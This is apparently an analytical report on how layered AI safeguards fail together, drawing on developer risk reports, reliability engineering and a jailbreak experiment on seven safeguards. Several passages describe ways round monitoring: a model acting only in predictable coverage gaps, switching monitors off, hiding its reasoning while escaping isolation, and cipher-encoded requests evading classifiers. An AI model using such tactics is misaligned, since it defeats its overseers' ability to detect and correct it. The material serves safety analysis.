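Clymer and colleagues give the most detailed published argument about how misuse safeguards combine. In their example, a developer has an assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as a lone person with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm from the assistant below a set threshold.

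The safeguards are refusal training, classifiers on the input and output, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks, and daily patching. Clymer and colleagues measure how long it takes to get a set of harmful requests answered, rather than multiplying the safeguards' miss rates, because a novice who has to spend months on jailbreaks may give up.

In the main test, a red team (people paid to attack the system) faces the refusals and the classifiers together. The result reflects any overlap between the two layers' failures, so the developer doesn't have to assume they fail independently. Testers keep their accounts because bans would interrupt the test too often. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer announces it and adds time to the tester's score. A second red team tries to get around the identity checks to determine how much time to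 add.

For example, suppose a tester spends 200 hours on jailbreaks and would have lost ten accounts on the way. If the second team needs 15 hours to obtain each new account, replacing them adds 150 hours and the tester's score becomes 350 hours. Because the number of bans comes from the same test as the jailbreaks, the method accounts for jailbreaks that also avoid detection. However, it misses the possibility that a person who is unusually good at jailbreaks is also unusually good at faking an identity. Average figures from two separate teams would then overstate how long that person needs.

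The developer next converts time into risk. Let Q be the number of dangerous requests a person would make per day if the assistant had no safeguards, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past them. The model assumes that safeguards delay progress without otherwise changing it:

chance of success with safeguards at time r/Q + E(r) = chance of success without safeguards at time r/Q

If a person makes five requests a day, a hundred requests take 20 days. If the safeguards add 60 days, the person has the same chance of success on day 80 as they would have had on day 20 with an unprotected assistant. The developer combines this with experts' estimates of how many people would persist that long. In this method, each safeguard adds to the delay, and a weak classifier can compensate for weak refusals as long as the total delay is long enough to deter people.

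The obvious danger is a universal jailbreak, a simple method of rewriting any question so that the assistant answers it as if it had no safeguards. It could spread online and defeat every layer for every user. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by having the assistant behave, from a chosen date, as though it had no protection. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, and the developer has promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month. The backup when all the layers fail together is therefore a fast response by the developer. This works for plans that take weeks or months, and the paper defines misuse attempts as plans of that length. They leave faster kinds of harm as an open question.

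At a higher level, the argument is only as strong as the weakest of three claims: the assistant adds no serious risk by any route other than the one tested, the safeguards keep the risk on that route below the threshold, and the developer will keep the safeguards in place. The first claim rests on expert judgement of the capability tests. For the third, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's procedures and the judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

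Weight theft, which made up nearly all of the risk in the two-route example, therefore gets a single line. That is defensible if the attacker is a lone novice with $30,000, but not if the attacker is a foreign intelligence service or a novice who can download weights that someone else stole.

Even the second claim holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, the red team is at least as capable as real novices, and the model behaves in tests as it does after release. If any of these assumptions is false, the estimates for all the safeguards are wrong in the same direction, and testing the safeguards together does not prevent this.

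### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic treats its measures against a misaligned model partly as substitutes. According to thezvi, Anthropic's report divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that pervades the model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It then breaks each risk into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unprevented. Training and evaluation mainly reduce the probability, while monitoring and containment reduce the unprevented fraction, and halving either the probability or the fraction halves the risk.

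These factors can be multiplied even if they aren't independent, as long as the last one applies specifically to cases where misalignment has actually occurred. Anthropic seems to adjust for this. It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" when the misalignment is known or limited to some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" when it is pervasive and unknown. The blogger finds even the weaker claim too optimistic and doubts that the company's monitors would notice pervasive misalignment that its tests had missed. This is a good objection, since both the tests and the monitors rely heavily on the model's written reasoning.

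Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as working out a complicated plan without writing it down, and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The layers can compensate for each other only as long as the models can't hide what they are doing, so the report treats this claim as necessary, and no amount of extra monitoring of written reasoning would replace it.

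For some threats, Anthropic also relies on the argument that a model would have to plan or act so many times to succeed that a monitor would eventually catch it. One monitor for internal use reads a 25% sample of the exchanges in which a common coding tool might take a consequential action. If the sample were random and the monitor detected every harmful action it read, the chance that ten harmful actions all went undetected would be only about 6%. But Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in monitoring coverage, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. A model that acted only in those gaps could take any number of harmful actions without any of them being sampled.

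The monitoring also has a second stage that filters out false alarms before people review roughly 50 cases a week. This stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms.

The report's most serious example of safeguards failing together involves misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside workers rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Blocking and logging were supposed to be two layers of protection, one to stop a dangerous exchange and the other to find it later, but The Next Web explains that a single setting meant for internal use had switched off both.

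Access control didn't make up for the loss. Outside vendors vetted the workers, and Anthropic concedes that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of them. The company later had a model check every message people had sent in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could run this check because it had stored the transcripts, but by then it was too late to prevent any misuse.

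Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, didn't consider these platforms as a source of risk. The company now rates the risk at that time as "low" rather than "very low", and believes that similar problems it doesn't know about are more likely than it had thought. More safeguards on the public service would not have closed the gap, because it was on a route that nobody had listed.

Two other routes get limited treatment. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offensive hacking has no chapter or formal rating of its own, although it drove more of the report's changes than anything else. thezvi criticises Anthropic for keeping its weight security at ASL-3, which leaves attacks by nation states out of scope.

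### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's argument for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, begins with an evaluation. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the model is OpenAI's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This finding requires OpenAI to have stronger safeguards during development and before release.

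Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints and monitoring among the added safeguards. Encrypting checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, protects against theft, while isolation and monitoring restrict what the model itself can do. OpenAI needs both kinds of protection, because encrypting a checkpoint doesn't stop the running model from breaking into someone's network.

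Much like Anthropic, OpenAI treats blocking and vetting as substitutes when controlling what users can do. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model at launch to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocked the creation of exploits. It planned to give members of Daybreak, a trusted-user programme, access to more complex work later.

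Isolation and monitoring could also back each other up if the model tried to escape its test environment, but it is uncertain whether they would. The analyst Patience (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's own documentation records a real decline in how easily monitors can read the model's reasoning for signs of misalignment. A model trying to break its isolation would have a strong incentive to hide that reasoning, so the monitor might fail most often when the isolation was under attack.

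The "Critical" rating measures how much damage the model could do, so it can't be used to estimate how often two safeguards fail on the same attempt. Multiplying the miss rates of Astra's isolation and monitoring assumes that the two fail independently, and the decline in monitoring is a reason to doubt that.

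## Why separately built safeguards fail on the same cases

Having two teams build safeguards without talking to each other isn't enough to make the safeguards independent, so it doesn't justify multiplying their miss rates. Two students who sit the same exam in separate rooms still tend to get the same questions wrong, because some questions are harder than others. Software engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1980s, when they hoped to make aircraft and nuclear reactors safer by running several versions of the same program at once.

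### How uneven difficulty makes failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered programs that different people write from the same specification. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x. Later authors call this the difficulty of the input. For safeguards, θ(x) is the chance that a safeguard from a randomly chosen team misses harmful case x.

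Suppose two teams work in complete isolation. On any particular case, each team's safeguard has the same chance θ(x) of a miss, whatever the other does, so both miss it with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)² over all cases. Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

joint miss rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two miss rates gives only the first term and leaves out the variance. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the cases that come up are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

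For example, suppose 10% of harmful cases are hard, and a safeguard misses each hard case with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.01. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. If two such safeguards failed independently across all harmful cases, they would both miss a fraction 0.059², or about 0.0035, of them. If they instead find the same cases hard, and fail independently only within each group, the fraction is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 0.025, which is about seven times as high.

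When the first safeguard misses a harmful case, that case is more likely to be a hard one. Only 10% of harmful cases are hard, but about 85% of those that get past the first safeguard are hard. The second safeguard therefore misses about 43% of the cases that the first one missed, although it misses only 5.9% of harmful cases overall. This happens even when the two safeguards share no code, data or staff.

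A third safeguard of the same kind reduces the joint miss rate to about 0.0125, and a fourth to about 0.006. Each one only halves the rate because almost all the remaining cases are hard. If the failures were independent, each would cut the rate by a factor of 17.

High reliability doesn't protect against this effect. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and on about 99% of inputs no program fails. The example requires a system that takes a majority vote among the programs to fail less than once in a billion inputs. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed when some inputs are harder than others to the degree the example assumes.

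### Different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats the same cases as hard for both teams. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They considered teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, and gave each method its own difficulty function. For safeguards A and B, the covariance of the two functions then replaces the variance:

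joint miss rate = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

If the same two safeguards have no hard cases in common, 10% of cases are hard only for A, 10% are hard only for B, and 80% are easy for both. The joint miss rate is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01², or about 0.0011. Each safeguard still misses 5.9% of cases, but both miss the same case about a third as often as they would if their misses were independent, and about 1/23 as often as two safeguards with the same hard cases.

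Most of this advantage disappears if the hard cases partly overlap. If half of B's hard cases are also hard for A, the joint miss rate is about 0.013, nearly four times the rate for independent safeguards. To do as well as independent safeguards, the two can share at most a tenth of their hard cases.

A developer should therefore choose a second safeguard that performs well on the cases the first finds hard. Two text classifiers from rival companies may both struggle with a dangerous request written in an obscure cipher, since both have to decipher it to detect the danger. The cipher doesn't affect an identity check. That check has its own hard cases, such as a well-forged passport, but these have no obvious connection with how people word their requests.

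Even so, a very different safeguard can be a bad choice if it is weak. Suppose B misses 60% of A's hard cases and 90% of the rest. The covariance is negative because B does better on A's hard cases than on the others, but the joint miss rate is about 0.038. With a second safeguard just like A, it would have been 0.025.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that managers seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of the available methods in enough detail to make this choice well. They also saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Using different methods is still sensible, but a developer can't claim better-than-independent protection just because two safeguards look different.

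### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Some engineers were then promoting N-version programming, in which a computer runs several versions of a program and uses the result most of them produce. The Airbus A310 already used two versions to control its slats and flaps.

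In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students (nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine) each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions only by email so that nobody would pick up hints in conversation. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

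Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests. For each input, a program had to produce 241 values, the last of which was the launch decision. They counted a failure if any value differed from the gold version's, or if the program hit an error such as the square root of a negative number. They counted a coincident failure whenever two or more programs failed on the same input, even if their wrong answers differed.

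The 27 programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on about 126. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

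Some pairs of versions gave no extra protection. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

Many of the mistakes were ones anyone might make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but can fail on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

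The experiment couldn't detect mistakes in the specification, though Knight and Leveson had taken care to debug it beforehand. If the specification had called for the wrong thing, all 27 programs and the gold version could have agreed on it, and the experiment would have recorded no failure. The same problem arises when a company tests its AI safeguards. If the testers use the company's own policy to decide which requests are harmful, they won't count a miss when a safeguard allows a harmful request that the policy overlooks.

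### The criticisms and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with poor testing and no proper development discipline, and that the problem was too small for the programs to vary much. They also said their own experiments had produced different results. In a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, the team removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

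Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA team was wrong to count identical faults. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in apparently unrelated parts of the code, so a shortage of identical faults doesn't show that failures are independent. They could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. A NASA project, whose members included Kelly, tested independence on 20 programs from four universities, using methods close to UCLA's, and also rejected it.

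The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported one. Knight and Leveson thought their short specification allowed more variety than UCLA's 64-page specification, which prescribed many of the algorithms. Both projects were tiny by industrial standards.

Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. In his view, a voting system gives a wrong result only if several programs make similar errors, so programs that fail in different ways shouldn't count as a system failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when it needs one has also failed. The objection hardly matters for AI filters, because a filter usually either allows a request or blocks it, so two filters that miss the same dangerous request make the same error.

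The criticism that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson suggested that students might make more random mistakes than professionals, and so fail together less often, but they had no data to show it. They also limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence, especially together with the NASA result, but an AI developer can't use it to predict how strongly two classifiers' failures will be correlated.

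### A second version still helps

The programs often failed together, but two were usually much better than one. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, while an average single program failed on about 700. A second program therefore caught roughly 98% of the first one's failures. If their failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together on only about 0.4 inputs in a million.

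Majority voting also helped. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that an average system of three programs failed on 37 inputs in a million, 19 times fewer than an average single program. But a developer who picked three programs at random couldn't be sure of an improvement. Some systems of three did considerably worse than some single programs, as they noted in their 2001 review.

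In the NASA data, voting improved reliability by a factor of between about 2 and about 64, depending on which sensor failures the experimenters simulated. The benefit was smallest in the conditions where the single programs were most reliable. The software engineer Les Hatton had argued in 1997 that the benefit would grow as programs improved. The Knight and Leveson data gave this some support, because removing the worst programs eventually increased the benefit, though not steadily. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the trend could go either way and that nobody could safely predict it for a new project.

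Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which professional programmers built software to commercial standards. A backup version masked about 70% of the main program's failures, much less than the 98% for an average pair of student programs.

### The beta factor

Components can also fail together from a common cause. Two emergency pumps might have seals from the same faulty batch, or a technician might leave both pumps' valves shut after maintenance. Engineers in the nuclear and process industries often summarise such failures with a single number, the beta factor.

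In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996), Littlewood defines the beta factor, β, as the probability that, if one channel of a system fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. If a component fails with probability Q, then βQ is the part it shares with the others and (1 − β)Q is the part that is its own. For two redundant components:

joint failure probability ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

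If each pump fails to start 1% of the time and β is 0.1, both fail about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. Nearly all of that 0.11% comes from βQ, which corresponds to the common-cause share γ in the bound on the joint miss rate.

Littlewood cites data in which β, the share of a component's failures that come from causes it has in common with the other components, ranges from 0.07 to 0.4. In one example, a system needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail 1.8% of the time. With a realistic allowance for common causes of failure, each can fail only about 0.5% of the time.

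To estimate β, engineers first decide which components could fail together. NUREG/CR-5485, a guide the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for this, groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The engineers then count past failures. If the records for many similar pairs of pumps show 95 events in which one pump failed and 5 in which both failed from a shared cause, then 10 of the 105 pump failures were shared, and β is about 0.095.

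With three or more components, β doesn't show whether a cause disables two of them or all of them. Many analysts therefore use the alpha-factor model, which estimates from past events how often failures involve one component, two components, and so on. O'Connor and Mosleh describe it in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* as one of the most widely adopted models. The NRC maintains a database of common-cause failures that supports it. When there are too few records, engineers can instead score a design on features such as the physical separation of its components and derive β from the score.

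These estimates are uncertain because shared failures are rare and analysts must judge which past events could happen at their own plant. The NRC warns that some of the uncertainties could lead analysts to overestimate the likelihood of common-cause failure. But it is also wary of treating a fault as isolated, so when inspectors find a deficiency in one component that could have affected the whole group, the NRC adjusts the estimated probability of a common-cause failure. In its experience, this is often a substantial part of the risk.

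Littlewood doubts that β stays the same as components improve. Suppose a pump fails 1% of the time, 0.9% from its own faults and 0.1% from shared ones, so β is 0.1. If the manufacturer eliminates two thirds of the pump's own faults, the pump fails 0.4% of the time, but β rises to 0.25. An engineer who kept using the old β would estimate the rate of shared failures at 0.04%, when it is still 0.1%. An AI company could make the same mistake if it measured how often two classifiers fail together, improved each against its own known weaknesses, and kept using the old ratio.

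### What AI safeguards share

The nuclear guide covers similarities in design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance and environment. Most of these have close counterparts in AI safeguards. The table lists five dependencies that a developer should look for, with an example of how each could cause a shared failure.

| Shared dependency | How safeguards could fail together |
|---|---|
| Base model | Two classifiers that a company adapts from one language model both misread a dialect that the model handles badly. |
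| Training data | Training and monitoring rely on the same collection of known attacks, so a new kind of attack is unfamiliar to both. |
| Policy text | The written policy leaves out a type of harm, so the model answers, the classifier allows it and the testers don't count it. |
| Infrastructure | A server outage, a faulty update or a wrong setting switches off several safeguards at once. |
| Staff | One team overlooks the same threat in every safeguard it designs, or one person's stolen password gives access to all of them. |

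Sharing a base model, training data or policy mostly makes the same particular cases hard for several safeguards. A request that gets through today may still get through next month, so testers may find it by running the same cases on every safeguard. Infrastructure failures instead affect nearly every case for a limited time. Ordinary tests may never coincide with one, so the developer also has to study past outages and practise switching components off.

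Staff can cause both kinds of failure. A team's blind spot makes certain cases hard until someone notices it, whereas an administrator's mistake can disable every safeguard for an afternoon or much longer. For example, a single setting switched off both blocking and logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms for eleven months.

Hiring a separate team removes only some of these dependencies. If two teams adapt the same base model, follow the same policy and run their classifiers on the same servers, they share the things most likely to make their classifiers fail together, even though they may have little else in common. Buying a classifier from another company could help more, but the supplier might have used the same public data or built on the same model, so the buyer has to ask about both.

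Complete separation is also rare and sometimes undesirable. Salako and Strigini note in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (2013) that separate developers often have similar educations and use the same reference books, and that corrections to a specification reach all of them. These can spread one mistaken view of the problem, but they also remove errors from every version. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 partly because separating the teams would have restricted the communication that helps engineers catch mistakes in the requirements.

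AI developers face the same choice when one team discovers a new attack and must decide whether to share it. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the second misses 20% of those that get past the first, so 2% get through both. If the teams share every attack they find, each classifier's miss rate might fall to 5%, but their remaining misses would probably overlap more because both would be trained on the same examples. If the second classifier then misses 30% of what gets past the first, only 1.5% of harmful requests get through, and sharing was worthwhile. If it misses 50%, 2.5% get through, so sharing has weakened the combined defense even though each classifier improved.

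## What changes when an attacker looks for the gaps

Suppose two classifiers both often miss harmful requests written in an obscure cipher, and one harmful request in ten thousand uses it. The cipher adds at most 0.01 percentage points to their joint miss rate, so a developer might reasonably ignore it. If an attacker discovers the weakness and writes every request in the cipher, most could get through, even though neither classifier has changed. The models of uneven difficulty take the mix of cases as given, so they don't account for an attacker who chooses it.

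### Whether probability still applies

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability is useful for reasoning about attackers, even though some security specialists reject it because attackers act on purpose. They compare this objection to an older one about software. Some engineers thought probability didn't apply to software failures, which they called "systematic" because a faulty program fails every time it receives the same input in the same state. But nobody knows which faults remain or when the inputs that trigger them will next turn up, so the people running the program still can't predict its failures.

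Attacks are uncertain in much the same way. An attacker knows what he will try but not whether it will work. The system's owner may know more about the defences, but doesn't know who will attack next or how. Since many attacks happen only once, Littlewood and Strigini treat the probabilities as degrees of belief rather than long-run frequencies. They concede that some of these probabilities are very hard to estimate, because a single attack by a hostile government leaves almost no data, unlike vandalism by large crowds. Even rough probabilities can show that one design is better than another under a wide range of assumptions, and they let outsiders check an expert's reasoning.

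This is a good reason to assign probabilities to attacks, but it doesn't mean that last year's probabilities will hold next year.

Littlewood and Strigini also warn that security researchers were repeating mistakes about independence from early work on fault-tolerant software. In one paper they quote, two encryption methods counted as independent if breaking one didn't help in breaking the other. That property is useful, but the same attacker could still break both methods for some other reason.

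Designers can make defences differ in three ways. With separation, they keep the defences apart, for instance on different power supplies, and can at best hope for independent failures. With forced diversity, they require different methods, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. With tailored diversity, they make each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others, so that ideally nothing gets through.

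How much any of this helps depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which direct traffic to the right addresses. They can keep the service going as long as one of them works.

| Attack | Effort compared with attacking one server |
|---|---|
| Physical attack on every site | Close to 13 times |
| Guessing a different strong password for each server | 13 times |
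| Exploiting a flaw that all the servers have | Barely more |
| Corrupting one server in a way that subverts the rest | No more |

Having several servers protects against an attacker who wants to switch them all off by force. But if an attacker can subvert the whole set through one server, the set is only as secure as its weakest server, and adding servers makes it less secure.

### When the mix of attacks changes

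Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring defences separately for each type of attack. If two detectors' misses are independent within each type, then:

joint miss rate = sum over types of (share of attacks × A's miss rate × B's miss rate)

For example, suppose detector A is good at recognising familiar attacks and detector B is better with new ones.

| | Familiar attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
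| A misses | 2% | 50% |
| B misses | 40% | 10% |
| Both miss | 0.8% | 5% |

If 90% of attacks are familiar, A misses 6.8% of all attacks and B misses 37%. Multiplying these gives 2.5%, but the joint miss rate is only 1.2%, because each detector is stronger on the type of attack where the other is weaker. A developer who measured this would have evidence that the detectors complement each other. If attackers switched entirely to new attacks, the joint miss rate would rise to 5%, about four times the measured rate and twice the rate expected if the detectors' misses were independent.

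An attacker who knows which type of attack works best faces the joint miss rate for that type, not the average across types. Protection then depends on the type that most often gets past both detectors, even though the detectors are redundant within each type. Improving both detectors on familiar attacks would not help against this attacker.

### Measuring effort instead of time

Reliability engineers often count failures per hour of operation. This makes little sense for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed counting the attacker's effort instead. Effort includes money, time and skill, and an attacker may spend it away from the target, for instance by studying a similar system. It can even be a bribe, where the amount matters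 and the duration doesn't. If E is the effort an attacker needs for the next breach, the basic measure of security is the chance that the system survives a given effort e:

R(e) = P(E > e)

The shape of this curve is hard to predict, because an attacker's chance of success in each further hour falls if they try their best ideas first and rises if they learn from failure. Even a failed attempt can be valuable, since someone who has ruled out half the possible passwords could sell the list. Littlewood and colleagues also asked whether a thousand people spending an hour each are as dangerous as one person spending a thousand hours. In the simplest model the two are equally dangerous, but Littlewood and colleagues doubted this. In a follow-up chapter, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) reported two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward.

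Testers of AI safeguards now routinely measure how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute's testers nevertheless found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. The effort also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, put the effort at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

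The research organisation FAR.AI tested four models from different companies for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but couldn't reliably break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who doesn't care which company's model provides the help will use the one that is cheapest to break, so for that attacker the industry as a whole is a weakest-link structure, however many layers of safeguards the best company has.

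### What a second lock costs an attacker

A second layer can greatly increase the effort an attacker needs, but mostly when each layer is already strong. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, worked this out for an electric motor and its controller, which exchange encrypted messages over three channels. The system acts on the message carried by the majority of channels, so an attacker has to forge messages on two channels to sabotage the motor.

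Suppose the attacker has narrowed down the possible keys and tries them in turn. Let τ be the effort he can afford, as a fraction of a complete search for one key. If all three channels use the same key, his chance of finding it is τ. If the keys differ, his best strategy is to search for one key until he finds it and spend whatever effort remains on another. His chance of finding both is then:

τ²/2

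The attacker has only one pool of effort, so his searches for both keys have to fit within τ. This halves his chance of finding both, compared with the τ × τ he would have, as for any two independent events, if he could spend the full τ on each key. Models of accidental failure have no such effect, because accidents on different channels don't draw on a shared pool of effort.

| Chance of success the attacker wants | Effort with one shared key | Effort with different keys | Increase |
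|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 times |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 times |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 3.2 times |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 2 times |

A second key is a serious obstacle to an attacker who can search only a small part of the possible keys, but it only doubles the work for one who can search them all. Gashi and colleagues conclude that using different keys substantially strengthens encryption that is already fairly strong, but adds very little if it is weak.

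The calculation assumes that the attacker can tell when he has found a key and that the first key gives no clue to the second. The second assumption may well be false for AI safeguards, since an attacker could learn something about the next classifier from a prompt that gets past the first. In that case, the second layer adds less protection than the table shows.

Gashi and colleagues also consider encryption products with secret flaws. Suppose one of five available products is flawed. If a designer picks one at random for all three channels, there is a 20% chance that the attacker can read and forge messages. If the designer uses three different products, the flawed one can affect only one channel, so the attacker never controls the majority needed for sabotage. But the chance that he can read at least one channel rises to 60%. The channels compensate for each other against sabotage, but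 the weakest one decides whether the attacker can spy. With these numbers, using different products reduces the overall risk only if sabotage would do more than twice as much harm as a leak.

### Three ways to measure whether safeguards fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that developers can mean three different things when they say two AI safeguards fail together, and that each meaning needs a different test.

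| Quantity | What testers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability to a behaviour | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts aimed at it | Whether an attacker can get the same harmful behaviour past each one |
| Shared failure on a prompt | Send identical prompts to every safeguard | Whether two safeguards miss the same input |
| What gets through the assembled stack | Attack the whole system | What the developer actually faces |

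An attacker might get instructions for the same crime past two safeguards by using a different prompt for each. Both safeguards are then vulnerable to that behaviour, even though each would catch the prompt that gets past the other. Two safeguards might also miss many of the same prompts, yet an attacker who can adapt to each might get different behaviours past them. The exact formula for the joint miss rate applies only when both safeguards face identical prompts. An earlier version of the study measured vulnerability to behaviours but described it as failure on the same inputs.

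Neither of these tests predicts what gets through the full stack of safeguards, because an attacker can look for prompts that get past every safeguard at once, and some safeguards change the input that later ones receive.

### An experiment with seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. They chose Vicuna for the main experiment because testers can't measure whether safeguards fail together if the safeguards hardly ever fail. They used 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark and ran each main attack three times.

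Two of the seven safeguards are simple filters, one for improbable text and one for odd strings of characters. Two are probes, which look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity at different depths. The other three are an instruction that reminds the model to refuse, a wrapper that runs several slightly altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority, and a separate AI classifier, called a guard model, that checks prompts and answers.

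With no safeguard, different runs of the same attack tended to succeed on the same behaviours, with an average correlation of 0.62. Only a clearly higher correlation between two safeguards would therefore be evidence that the pairing was at fault, and no pair showed one. The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Five were above 0.62, but by at most 0.026, which is small compared with the 0.094 spread across the three no-safeguard estimates.

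Most of the correlation came from some behaviours being easier to elicit than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how often each behaviour succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation across the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

As Alotaibi and Ahmed say, this doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently. The result is also less informative than it looks, because most of these safeguards barely worked. The attack succeeded 74% of the time without protection. Of the six safeguards other than the guard model, five left the success rate between 72% and 75%, and the sixth, the wrapper, reduced it to 65%. Comparing two safeguards that stop almost nothing is much like comparing two runs with no safeguard, so we would expect a correlation of about 0.62.

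The guard model cut attack success from 0.74 to 0.03. Its correlations with the other safeguards were low, between 0.014 and 0.110, but this doesn't show that they complement it well. The guard model failed on 3% of behaviours and the improbable-text filter on 72%, and with failure rates that far apart, φ can't exceed about 0.11. Their correlation of 0.110 is therefore about as high as it could be, which means the filter failed on practically every behaviour that the guard model failed on.

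In the test with identical prompts, the improbable-text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 but barely changed the outcome, because nearly all of those would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend also running the same prompts on the unprotected model.

### What got through the assembled stack

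Alotaibi and Ahmed note that researchers have already defeated whole safeguard pipelines. In their own experiment, the attack succeeded on 2.3% of attempts against all seven safeguards together and 3% against the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Because the guard model provided nearly all the protection, they also tested the other six safeguards together without it.

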